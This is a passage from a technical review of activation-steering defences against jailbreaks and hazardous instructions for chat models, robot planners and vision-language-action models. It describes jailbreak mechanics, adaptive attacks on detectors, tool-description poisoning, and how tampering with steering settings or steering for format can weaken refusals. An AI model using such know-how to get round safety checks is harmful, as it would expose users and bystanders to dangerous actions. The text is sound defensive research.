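Research on chatbots suggests why a small change might be enough. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared harmless requests, openly harmful ones, and jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised so that the model complies. They subtracted the hidden states of harmless requests from those of harmful ones and looked for the words in the model's vocabulary that best matched the difference. In the open model Mistral-7B, these words included "caution" and "warning". For four of the nine types of jailbreak, the list again included "caution", so the hidden states still carried a warning despite the disguise. The difference between jailbreaks and openly harmful requests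 often matched words such as "sure" and "yes". The disguise had apparently added a tendency to comply that outweighed the warning. A defence can strengthen the warning, weaken the tendency to comply, or both.

The "safe direction" usually points towards the hidden states of requests that the model refuses, so steering along it makes the model represent a request as more dangerous.

### Adding, removing and rotating

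The simplest operation is addition, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where *v* is now the safe direction.

The second removes an unwanted component. If *u* is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1, then *h*·*u* measures how much of it the hidden state contains, and the operator subtracts exactly that amount:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

The third rotates the hidden state within a plane. The operator chooses two perpendicular directions of length 1, the safe direction *s* and another direction *t*. Let *a* = *h*·*s* and *b* = *h*·*t*, and let *r* be the part of *h* outside the plane. Rotating by an angle θ from *t* towards *s* gives

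*h*′ = *r* + (*a* cos θ + *b* sin θ)*s* + (*b* cos θ − *a* sin θ)*t*

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (0, 5), and the safe direction is (1, 0).

| Operation | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 5) | 5 |
| Add 5 units of the safe direction | (5, 5) | 7.07 |
| Rotate by 45° towards the safe direction | (3.54, 3.54) | 5 |

Both new states point in the same direction and differ only in length. Removing a direction also changes a state's length. For example, taking the unwanted direction (1, 0) out of the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), so the length falls from 5 to 4.

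Length matters because each layer of a language model adds its output to the state it receives. An update of length 1 is 20% as long as a state of length 5, but only 14% as long as one of length 7.07. If steering makes the state much longer, the later layers have less influence than they had in training, and the text may become repetitive or incoherent. Rotation does not change the length, so it may protect fluency.

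The drawback of rotation is that it shrinks the original value, which addition leaves unchanged. In the example, the 5 in the second position falls to 3.54, and a rotation of 90° would give (5, 0), erasing it completely. A planner steered that far might write a fluent plan unrelated to the request.

### Concept Enhancement Engineering

In 2025, Yang and colleagues published Concept Enhancement Engineering (CEE), a steering method for robots that plan with a language model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists CEE as a jailbreak defence for task planning, alongside safety prompts and plan checks.

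CEE extracts concepts associated with safe behaviour from the model's hidden states and uses them to define a subspace, a small set of directions and all their combinations. While the planner runs, CEE rotates the hidden state towards the safe concepts within that subspace. A subspace can cover more than a single direction can. For instance, if avoiding violence and avoiding fire correspond to different directions, one plane contains both.

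The rotation uses spherical linear interpolation, or slerp. For a hidden state *h* and a target *s* of the same length, with an angle Ω between them, slerp moves *h* a fraction *f* of the way along the arc:

*h*′ = [sin((1 − *f*)Ω) *h* + sin(*f*Ω) *s*] / sin Ω

With *h* = (0, 5), *s* = (5, 0) and *f* = 0.5, both weights are 0.707 and the result is again (3.54, 3.54). Each state rotates by *f*Ω, so a state that already points almost the right way hardly moves, and no state can overshoot the target. Adding a fixed vector instead moves every state by the same distance.

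These geometric properties do not establish that a robot does less harm. That depends on whether the extracted concepts include the relevant hazards and on how the rotation affects safe tasks. To determine this for a planner, one would need to measure the hazard success rate, the false-positive rate and the task completion rate.

Four general methods, including JBShield, provide measurements of the choices that any steering method has to make. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a single vector to a small part of the hidden state. NullSteer, from *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), limits steering to directions that ordinary requests do not use. CR-VLM, from *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lets the operator choose what a vision-language model should refuse.

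| Method | Change to the hidden state | When it acts | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Antidote | Adds a vector | On every request | Nine chat models |
| JBShield | Adds one vector and subtracts another | When its detector fires | Five chat models |
| NullSteer | Adds a vector that depends on the state | On every request, with almost no effect on ordinary ones | Three vision-language models |
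| CR-VLM | A small trained network predicts the new state | When a trained gate opens | Four vision-language models |

None of the four teams tested its method on a robot or a robot's planner. Their results come from chat prompts or questions about images.

### Which direction

A developer can estimate the direction from differences of means, as for a probe. Shen and colleagues instead pool the hidden states of harmless and harmful prompts and take the first principal component, the direction along which the states vary most. They leave jailbreaks out of this step, so the later tests show whether a direction found from plain requests also works on disguised ones. The method assumes that harmfulness is the largest difference between the prompts. If the harmful prompts were also much longer, the direction might partly represent length.

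JBShield strengthens a model's warning signal and weakens its tendency to comply, treating each as a direction in the model's hidden states. To find the warning direction, it pairs harmful and harmless prompts at random, subtracts one hidden state from the other in each pair, and takes the main direction of those differences. It finds the compliance direction in the same way, from pairs of jailbreaks and openly harmful prompts. Leaving out the step that strengthens the warning raised the average success rate of attacks from 2% to 12%, and leaving out the step that weakens compliance raised it to 13%.

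Many open vision-language models answer questions even when the prompt tells them to refuse, so comparing their hidden states with and without that prompt mostly captures the change in wording. CR-VLM therefore appends a fixed refusal such as "Sorry," to each forbidden question and measures how the hidden state changes when the model processes that refusal. This method may be useful for planners built on open models with weak safety training.

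A steering direction taken from chat data may still be wrong for a household robot. JBShield and Jailbreak Antidote used collections of plainly harmful prompts, which don't resemble situational hazards such as a fork in a microwave. As with a probe, these hazards need their own training examples, set inside the planner's full prompt. The developer also has to check that steering makes the planner withhold the executable plan as well as apologise.

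Removing a component assumes that the harmful concept has a direction to itself. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that it generally does not. Developers can erase a harmful concept without damaging ordinary abilities if the model represents concepts linearly, but not in the general non-linear case. In a kitchen robot, for example, much of what the model represents about a knife would be the same whether the request is to slice bread or to threaten somebody.

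PRISM's success as a linear probe does not answer this objection, because a direction that can be used to detect danger can also carry information the planner needs for safe tasks. *Concept Concentration* addresses the problem by training the model to identify any unsafe concept before it decides how to respond, which makes harmful and harmless states easier to separate. This may work well, but it gives up steering's main practical advantage of not having to retrain the model.

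### Which layers and tokens

Early layers mostly represent wording. At layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, Shen and colleagues found that the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts were mixed together, while the jailbreaks, with their unusual phrasing, formed separate clusters. In deeper layers, the harmful and harmless prompts separated, and the jailbreaks lay between them. Steering at an early layer is therefore likely to change how the model responds to style more than how it responds to danger. Steering at a very late layer leaves few calculations that could turn the change into a different plan.

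JBShield chooses the layer by measurement. For each layer *L*, it averages the cosine similarity between the hidden states of paired harmful and harmless prompts:

*S*<sub>L</sub> = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*h*<sub>L</sub>(harmful prompt *i*), *h*<sub>L</sub>(harmless prompt *i*))

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two states point the same way. JBShield strengthens the warning at the layer with the lowest average similarity, where the two kinds of prompt differ most. It uses a similar comparison to choose the layer where it weakens compliance. NullSteer instead uses layer 14 in models with 7 billion parameters and layer 20 in those with 13 billion.

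Jailbreak Antidote changes the model's internal state only at the last token of the prompt. The model produces the first token of its answer from that position, so a change there most directly affects whether the answer begins with a refusal. JBShield changes the internal state at every token in its chosen layers.

The choice of which tokens to steer matters more for a planner than for a chatbot. A plan may only become dangerous at its fifth step, and a change to the prompt's last token can affect that step only indirectly, through attention. Steering every token acts on the whole plan, but it also affects the action and object names, which have to be exact. A chatbot's answer is still usable if steering changes a few words, but a controller that accepts only 17 actions will reject any other. The controller may also carry out a plan even if steering has removed the step that turns off the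 stove. The chat tests don't measure either of these problems.

A developer can also limit steering to part of each hidden state. Jailbreak Antidote keeps only the largest entries of its direction *d*:

*h*′ = *h* + α(*d* ⊙ *m*)

Here *m* is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Keeping 5% of the entries, or about 205 of 4,096, protected the models about as well as keeping all of them. But keeping all of them sharply reduced the quality of ordinary answers, and keeping only 0.5% gave little protection.

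### How strongly

A larger α makes the model refuse more jailbreaks and, eventually, more ordinary requests. Shen and colleagues measured protection on nine models with 100 harmful prompts and ten types of attack. Two of the models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, have the same published protection figures as each other for every defence, which looks like a copying error. The other seven blocked an average of 59.9% of harmful prompts without a defence and 89.2% with Jailbreak Antidote. With Jailbreak Antidote, Llama-3-70B blocked 100%, but Llama-3.1-8B blocked only 78.0%, less than the 86.6% it blocked with a defence that rephrases the prompt several times.

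The researchers compared each steered model's answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's, so a score of 50% means equal quality. The seven models scored between 47.4% and 53.5%, while the rephrasing defence scored between 26.6% and 34.0%. Steering evidently did little harm to normal answers. But this test doesn't focus on the harmless requests that steering is most likely to block, which are those that resemble dangerous ones, such as asking a robot to bring a knife to the chopping board.

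JBShield calculates the strength from data. It measures how far harmful prompts lie along the warning direction on average, does the same for harmless ones, and adds the difference:

δ = mean(*h*·*v* for harmful prompts) − mean(*h*·*v* for harmless prompts)

If the averages are 7 and 3, JBShield adds 4 units. The shift is therefore about the size of a difference that occurs naturally in the model, which makes excessive steering less likely. Calculating the shift this way also means that nobody has to tune its size for each model.

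Steering takes very little computing time. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, and adding a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 more. Jailbreak Antidote had the shortest running time of the defences in its comparison, several of which lengthen the prompt or run the model more than once.

### Always, or only when a probe fires

Steering every request in the same way can make a model useless. In one test of CR-VLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B was allowed to answer biology questions but had to refuse questions on other school subjects. Before steering, it refused nothing. When steered by a version of CR-VLM that had learned only to refuse, it refused 95% of the forbidden questions, but also 97% of the permitted ones.

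The full version adds training terms that penalise any change to the hidden states of permitted questions and keep a gate closed for them. Another term pushes the average changes for permitted and forbidden questions towards a right angle, so that the network cannot learn one shift for everything. Refusals fell to 0.5% of permitted questions and stayed at 95% of forbidden ones. Without the right-angle term, the model refused between 80.5% and 100% of permitted questions in the six subject areas tested.

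Across all four models and six subject areas, human reviewers found that CR-VLM refused 79.5% to 99.5% of forbidden questions and 0% to 10.5% of permitted ones. When the restriction was written into the prompt instead, the models refused at most 28.5% of forbidden questions. CR-VLM needed only 200 permitted and 200 forbidden examples for each restriction, so an operator could plausibly set different limits for a nursery and a workshop. However, biology differs from other subjects in vocabulary, so telling them apart is much easier than telling a safe use of a microwave from a dangerous one.

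JBShield uses a separate detector, a probe that tests two conditions. It subtracts the average harmless state from the new request's state and measures the result's cosine similarity to the warning direction. It then subtracts the average openly harmful state from the request's state and measures the result's similarity to the compliance direction. JBShield steers only if both similarities exceed their thresholds. Thirty prompts of each kind (harmless, harmful and jailbreak) are enough to set it up for one type of attack.

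JBShield is supported by better evidence than most steering methods. Across five models and nine types of attack, it reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 2%, because the detector did not flag most ordinary questions. The researchers also tested three types of adaptive attack, which searched for prompts that would weaken the warning signal and strengthen the compliance signal. Each type succeeded in 4% of attempts or fewer on average, although one reached 18% on Vicuna-7B.

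The detector was less reliable on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The researchers took 850 role-play jailbreaks and replaced the harmful content with something benign. The detector wrongly flagged 81% of them on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, but only 3% on Llama-2-7B. A household robot may well get harmless role-play requests, such as a child asking it to play a pirate while it fetches a spoon. The developer would have to test the detector on the model used in the robot.

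The two conditions leave a more serious gap for robots. JBShield leaves openly harmful requests to the model's own refusal training, which works fairly well in chat. But a request to microwave a fork contains no jailbreak, so the detector should not fire, and the planner's refusal training is weakest on this kind of hazard. A developer could replace the detector with a probe trained on situational hazards, such as PRISM. But if the same probe also decides whether to block the request, anything it misses gets past both the blocking and the steering.

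### Limiting steering to directions that ordinary requests do not use

NullSteer is designed to steer selectively without a detector. The developer collects the hidden states of many harmless requests as the columns of a matrix *H*<sub>b</sub>, then looks for a steering matrix that gives zero when multiplied by any of these columns, so that harmless requests pass through unchanged. The directions such a matrix can use form the null space of the harmless states.

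To find it, the developer decomposes the matrix *H*<sub>b</sub>*H*<sub>b</sub>ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures how much the harmless states vary along it. Directions with eigenvalues close to zero are the ones that harmless requests hardly use. If the columns of *Û* are these directions, then *P* = *ÛÛ*ᵀ is a projection that keeps only the part of a hidden state lying along them. NullSteer then computes

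*h*′ = *h* + λΔ*Ph*

where λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix that the method learns from harmful examples.

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, and the third is always zero for harmless requests. *P* then keeps only the third number. A harmless state (2, 4, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0), so NullSteer adds nothing to it. A jailbreak with the state (2, 4, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3), and Δ turns this remainder into a push towards refusal. The push grows with the state's distance from the harmless region.

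The method learns Δ by making the push for harmful examples match a set of refusal states *R*, with a penalty on large changes:

minimise ‖Δ*PH*<sub>m</sub> − *R*‖² + γ‖Δ*P*‖²

*H*<sub>m</sub> holds the hidden states of the harmful examples, and γ sets the size of the penalty. Zhu and colleagues add another term intended to suppress harmful directions, but minimising it as printed would pull the change towards those directions, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

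The tests used images that the researchers had subtly altered to make the model comply with harmful prompts. Under the strongest version of this attack on MiniGPT-4, 7.32% of attempts succeeded against NullSteer, compared with 9.09% against ASTRA, an earlier steering method, and 37.27% against a defence that converts images into text. At a medium attack strength, the success rate was 4.55% against NullSteer and 5.00% against ASTRA on Qwen2-VL, and 8.75% and 10.91% respectively on LLaVA-1.5. Both steering methods therefore let through far fewer attacks than image conversion did on MiniGPT-4, but the null-space constraint added only a little protection. Its main purpose is to preserve ordinary performance, and the researchers found that NullSteer performed comparably to the unsteered models on general benchmarks.

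The guarantee covers only harmless requests that resemble the ones in *H*<sub>b</sub>. If the developer collected kitchen tasks and the robot moves to a garage, harmless requests about tools may fall outside the protected region and trigger steering. Missing a harmful request is more worrying. A request that creates a situational hazard uses ordinary words about ordinary objects, so its hidden state may lie mostly inside the protected region. *P* would then remove most of what distinguishes it from a harmless request, and the planner would proceed almost as if there were no defence. Nobody has measured how often this happens with household hazards.

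### Steering a software agent

The experiment closest to steering a robot planner involves software agents that call tools. These agents read a description of each tool, as a planner does for each function it can call, and an attacker can hide instructions in a description. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests steering against this attack on one model, Qwen3-8B.

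Fixed vectors could substantially change the agent's resistance to hidden instructions, and more frequent refusals did not fully explain the change. A difference-of-means vector often worked by making the hidden instruction less prominent, so that it interfered less with the user's request. Another vector, built from features that a separate network extracted from the hidden states, often interrupted loops in which the model's reasoning kept reinforcing itself. A third method, which generated a new vector for each input, could give stronger protection but easily steered too far.

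A robot that reads a malicious sign while carrying laundry does better to ignore the sign than to refuse the whole task. A test that counts only refusals would miss this difference. It would also fail to identify an agent that resists the attack because steering has left it unable to do anything useful, so the paper calls for tests of ordinary ability alongside the protection figures.

### When steering for another purpose weakens refusals

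Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, which can undo some of the safety training. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such uses on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The first made the models more willing to comply with harmless requests, using a direction derived from 100 harmless instructions with compliant and refusing answers. The second made them write valid JSON, a structured text format that other software can read, using a direction derived from 400 examples.

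Both worked as intended. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1% on Gemma and from 9% to 6% on Llama-2. The share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% on Llama-2, from 69% to 81% on Gemma and from 63% to 69% on Llama-3.

The researchers then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests, both as written and with automated attacks that kept rewording them. The attackers could not see or change the steering. Steering made the models easier to attack, with success rates above 80% and in some cases close to 99% when the automated attacks were added. The training examples contained nothing harmful, and one of the two directions concerned only the format.

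The researchers attribute this to the first few tokens of the answer. Safety training works largely by making the model likely to open with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". Steering towards compliance or JSON makes a different opening more likely, and once the model has begun that way, it tends to continue. They also found that steering moved the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones.

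Robot developers have reason to use format steering, because a controller needs plans in an exact format. Two steering vectors can also interfere directly. In the earlier example, adding 5 units of the safe direction (1, 0) moved the state to (5, 5). If the developer also adds 5 units of a format direction, (−0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (2, 9), and the safe component falls from 5 to 2. The developer can check for this before deployment by calculating *v*·*u* for the two directions at the same layer. A negative result means that one partly cancels the other. A result of zero does not prove safety, because later layers may still combine the two changes, so the refusal tests need repeating whenever any steering vector changes.

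### Access to the model

All these methods need access to the hidden states, so an operator who rents a model over the internet has to leave any steering to the provider. The operator can still use a plan check and a physical filter.

Even with full access, the operator can't copy a vector from one model to another. Hidden states differ in length and meaning between models, so each new model needs its own directions, layers, strengths and thresholds. Fine-tuning may move the directions, so a fine-tuned model needs to be calibrated again. For chat attacks, JBShield calibrates with only 90 prompts. A robot would need enough examples of household hazards, in the planner's own prompt format, to cover the situations it will meet.

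Write access also gives an attacker a new target. When Shen and colleagues made α negative, their models became less safe than with no steering. An intruder who can change that one number can therefore make the model less safe without touching its weights. The operator has to protect the steering vectors and their settings as carefully as the weights, and check them each time the robot starts.

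## Steering models that output motion directly

Steering can strengthen a chat model's refusals because safety training has already taught the model to refuse, but a VLA may not have learned to refuse at all. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to predict a demonstrator's action from the camera images and the instruction. The demonstrations normally show robots completing tasks, not declining them. The model also doesn't output words, so the closest it can come to refusing is to output motor commands that keep the arm still or return it to its starting position.

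A VLA keeps computing these commands from new pictures, often over several hundred steps, and they have to stay safe for the whole run. Li and colleagues note that errors compound over such sequences and that a slow defence may act too late. An edit that produces the right action for one picture may therefore fail to change what the robot ends up doing.

Training a model only on harmless tasks can make it better at dangerous ones. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that need the same movement but differ in whether it is dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The researchers trained four VLAs on the safe versions only. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. On a real arm, the π<sub>0</sub> model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones, which the researchers staged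 with harmless stand-ins. These models evidently had little or no tendency to refuse that steering could strengthen.

### Telling OpenVLA what not to do

Srivastava and Aqlan tested prohibitions in LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks that share one scene. The robot might have to put a bowl on the stove or on a plate, and it can tell which only from the instruction. They used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on these tasks.

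With plain instructions, the model completed the task in 78% of 352 runs. With prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", it did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and reached no goal in the other 25. In 92 matched cases with the same task and starting position, it did the task 81 times when asked to and 76 times when told not to, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.30).

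The model's activations did encode the word "not". At layer 4, a linear classifier perfectly distinguished instructions containing "not" from ones with an equally short neutral addition, and at layer 28 accuracy was still 76%. But a probe for the goal gave the named task a probability of at least 0.73 up to layer 28, with or without "not". None of the ten training instructions contained a negation, so the model had no examples of how a negation should change its actions.

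The π<sub>0.5</sub> model, which has a different design, had the same problem. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) told it "do not" followed by a task, and it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs.

Changing the instruction partway through a run was also unreliable. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in only 35% of 285 runs. It stalled in most of the others and completed a wrong goal in 23.

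### Finding the goal with activation patching

To find out where OpenVLA represents its goal, Srivastava and Aqlan used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. They ran the model twice on the same camera image, first with the instruction for one task, *c*, and then with the instruction for another, *d*, and saved the hidden states each time. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer they replaced the hidden states of selected tokens with those from the second run. If the model then produces the action for *d*, the selected tokens at that layer carry the information that determines which of the two tasks it performs.

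The researchers measured the effect on the first action token:

ρ = (LD − LD<sub>c</sub>) / (LD<sub>d</sub> − LD<sub>c</sub>)

LD is the model's score for the first action token of *d* minus its score for the first action token of *c*. The subscripts mark the two unpatched runs. Suppose LD is −4 with instruction *c* and 6 with instruction *d*, and the patch raises it from −4 to 5.4. Then ρ = 9.4/10 = 0.94, so the patch had 94% of the effect of changing the instruction.

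Patching the instruction tokens gave a median ρ of 0.94 at layer 8 and 0.69 at layer 12, but only 0.18 from layer 16 onward. Patching the last prompt token gave 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onward. The instruction tokens therefore hold most of the information about the goal before layer 12. Between layers 12 and 16, much of it reaches the last prompt token, where the model produces the first action token.

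### Redirecting the robot

The researchers then tried to make the robot carry out a task other than the one it was given. Some edits added a fixed vector calculated from other runs, and others patched in hidden states that the model produced when given the other task's instruction.

| Edit | Layer | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vectors at the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors, or patches applied once before the first action token | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
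| Patch at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patch at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

A single patch fails at the later layers because each action consists of several tokens. Patching the last prompt token at layer 16 transferred 95% of the change in the first dimension of movement, but at most 4% in the other five. The later action tokens could still attend to the original instruction.

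Success on single images also did not reliably predict success in complete runs. In tests on separate images, one set of vectors transferred 47% to 100% of the change in each dimension, but it redirected none of 18 runs.

The patch at every action token is more useful for understanding the model than for defending a robot. It requires running the model a second time at every step with the desired instruction, and an operator who has that instruction could simply give it to the robot. The fixed vectors at layer 8 are more practical because the developer can calculate them in advance. But they replace one familiar task with another, so stopping the robot is simpler if the operator only wants to prevent a task.

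All the successful edits come from one simulated scene, with three pairs of tasks, each tested in both directions from three starting positions. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 44% to 84% for the layer-8 result and 61% to 94% for the layer-24 result.

Srivastava and Aqlan also used the goal probe as a monitor that raises an alarm when the apparent goal is not an allowed one. It flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did the forbidden task, but also all 25 in which the robot stalled, so it was no better than searching the instruction for the word "not". It worked better when the instruction changed partway through, with an AUC of 0.88 for detecting that the robot had not followed the new instruction, measured between runs of the same task pair. A classifier that used only the camera image and the instruction reached 0.87, so using the hidden states added no measurable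 benefit. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction.

### Other designs may replay a recorded movement

VLAs differ in how they combine images, words and movement. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues warn in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that findings about language models do not automatically carry over to them. In a comparison of five VLAs, Grant and colleagues recorded the hidden states from one task and inserted them at every step of another task in a different scene.

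With π<sub>0.5</sub>, the robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, at 52.1% and 57.0% by a similar measure. On a real UR10e arm running π<sub>0.5</sub>, the insertion made the robot do the recorded task in all 26 runs for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. Without the insertion, the robot did the recorded task in none of 49 runs.

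However, the robot was repeating a path and barely adjusting to the scene. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs, closing on empty air or picking up the wrong block. A defence that inserted a recorded "safe" movement could therefore make the robot hit a person who was not there during the recording.

Editing the goal at the instruction tokens may be more promising. In four of the five designs, such an edit made the robot choose the right task even with no instruction. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, the later version of OpenVLA with continuous output. In one group of tasks where the scene made the goal obvious, it succeeded in 96% of runs with an empty instruction. If a model barely uses the instruction, editing its representation of the instruction is unlikely to prevent much.

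### Speed and height

Other research has steered how a VLA carries out a task, such as how fast it moves or how high it lifts an object. Controlling style in this way may improve safety in some situations. For example, carrying a cup higher could help it clear an obstacle, but the cup would also have further to fall.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), steered individual neurons. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum

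FFN(*x*) = Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) *w*<sub>i</sub>

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is a fixed vector and *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the activity of neuron *i* for the input *x*. The researchers looked up which words in the model's vocabulary best matched each vector. They then selected neurons associated with a word such as "slow" and fixed their activity at a constant value while the model ran.

One study tested OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. Steering with "fast" neurons produced hand movements that were on average 27.73% larger than steering with "slow" neurons did. The study also tested π<sub>0</sub>-FAST on a real UR5 arm, with ten runs per condition. Steering with "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, while "high" neurons made little difference.

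The real-robot test provides limited evidence about steering speed because the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the computer calculated the steered ones for comparison. In those calculations, the "slow" neurons reduced the size of the movements the model predicted, and the "fast" ones again had little effect. The researchers had also trained the model on demonstrations at different heights and speeds, so it had already learned the variations they wanted to produce.

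*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that this kind of neuron steering did not work reliably when applied to 20 "up" neurons in OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal. At the lower strength, the robot carried objects slightly lower on two test tasks, and its success rate on the other eight fell from 96% to 63%. At double the strength, it almost never completed a task.

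Their alternative was to keep the model's 7 billion parameters fixed and train an added adjustment with as few as 8 parameters. The training rewarded the robot for carrying objects higher while still completing the task. When an evolutionary search was used to train 256 parameters, the robot carried a bowl about 120 mm higher on one training task and 135 mm higher on the other, with 92% success. On a bowl task not used in the training, it carried the bowl 74 mm higher with 80% success.

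But average success on the eight untrained tasks fell from 96% to 24%. A different training method, scaled to 60% of its full strength, kept success on those tasks at 93% while raising the carrying height by 32 mm. These results all come from simulation, with one training run for each configuration. A developer who measured only the steered tasks could easily miss a drop in success on the others.

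### Steering only when a run is going wrong

Temporal steering changes the strength of an edit during a run. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. For each task, the method uses 24 earlier runs, labelled as successes or failures, to find the feature whose pattern of rises and falls best separates the two groups.

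During a new run, the software compares the feature's recent history with those earlier runs. It steers only if it has enough history for a meaningful comparison and the pattern looks more like failure than success. It then chooses the strength and sign of the edit that should bring the pattern closest to success. This adds about 16 milliseconds per decision to π<sub>0.5</sub>.

The tests covered π<sub>0.5</sub> and Fast-WAM, a related kind of robot model, with 200 runs per simulated task and 30 per real one.

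| Model | Test | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | Nine simulated tasks with grippers | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | Nine simulated tasks with robotic hands | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| Fast-WAM | The same gripper tasks | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| Fast-WAM | The same hand tasks | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | Three tasks on a real robot | 31.1% | 52.2% |

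The timing of the steering made a large difference. On eight further simulated tasks, the full method raised the success rate from 23.63% to 36.13%, but steering without its two conditions lowered it to 22.38%.

The method improved reliability, and fewer failures may mean fewer dropped objects. But the real-robot tests used harmless tasks: folding cloth, moving a ping-pong ball and pushing a cube. The method makes the robot more likely to finish whatever it is doing, so by itself it could also make a harmful task more likely to succeed.

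### Steering to prevent harm

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested steering against harmful instructions in *SAFE-Dict*. They compiled a list of concepts from robot tasks, such as "bowl" and "gasoline", and used a language model to write example sentences and give each concept a harmfulness weight *w*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1. They then calculated one direction per concept from the last layer's hidden states for these sentences.

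While the robot runs, the software approximates the hidden state *h* as a combination of these directions, *h* ≈ *Dz*. The columns of *D* are the directions, and each entry *z*<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly a concept is present. The danger score is

*s*(*h*) = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> |*z*<sub>i</sub>|

If it exceeds a threshold, the software reduces the eight riskiest entries by 60% and then rebuilds the hidden state, keeping any part the concepts did not explain.

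In simulation, the defence cut the success rate of harmful instructions, such as putting a can of petrol on a lit stove, from 84.7% to 7.8% for OpenVLA and from 86.3% to 9.1% for π<sub>0.5</sub>. Success on ordinary tasks fell by less than three percentage points. A safety prompt left the harmful success rates above 40% and reduced success on ordinary tasks by more than ten points.

This is the most direct evidence that steering a VLA can reduce harm, but it mainly covers explicit hazards. The harmfulness weight depends on the concept, not on what the robot is asked to do with it, so a request to move petrol away from a heater could also trigger the defence. The defence's effectiveness also depends on the list of concepts. In a test on a vision-language model, harmful instructions succeeded 10.9% of the time with a list built for that test and 27.6% with a list from another benchmark. Wen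 and colleagues acknowledge that hazards outside the list may go undetected.

A low success rate may also hide dangerous behaviour. If steering disrupts the robot's movements after it picks up the petrol can, the task fails, but the robot may drop the can beside the stove. Chen and colleagues therefore record when the robot first approaches the object, when it reaches a position from which harm is imminent, and when the harm occurs. In simulation, π<sub>0</sub> completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point of imminent harm in 61%.

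They also retrained the model on an equal mix of safe demonstrations and examples of the robot backing away from dangerous tasks. This reduced the two figures to 4% and 6%. On the real arm, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4% (2 of 500 runs), while success on safe tasks stayed about the same. Most of the remaining failures in simulation involved safe and dangerous tasks that looked or sounded very similar. Retraining is a strong alternative to steering for operators who can do it.

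A safety claim for a steering method would need tests on the same kind of paired tasks, using the model and robot that the operator intends to use, and measuring near misses as well as completed harm. It would also need many more runs than most of these experiments had. Even if none of 18 independent runs ends in harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs with no harm.

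## Checking the plan against the scene

A plan check tests the planner's written plan before the robot moves, and it works even with a rented model. Because the check applies to the plan, not the request, rewording a request doesn't help an attacker if the plan stays the same.

Safety rules are too general to check directly against a specific plan. A plan lists regions to visit and objects to handle, but a rule such as "do not harm anyone" refers to none of them. Before software can apply the rule, a person or another model has to turn it into conditions on particular actions in a particular room.

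### Linear temporal logic

Engineers often write these conditions in linear temporal logic (LTL). According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what agents built on language models may do. An LTL formula is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot turns on the stove". Ordinary logic combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). LTL adds operators for time: G means "always", F "now or at some later step", X "at the next step" and U "until" (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, 2026).

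| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G ¬goto(stairs)` | The robot never goes to the stairs |
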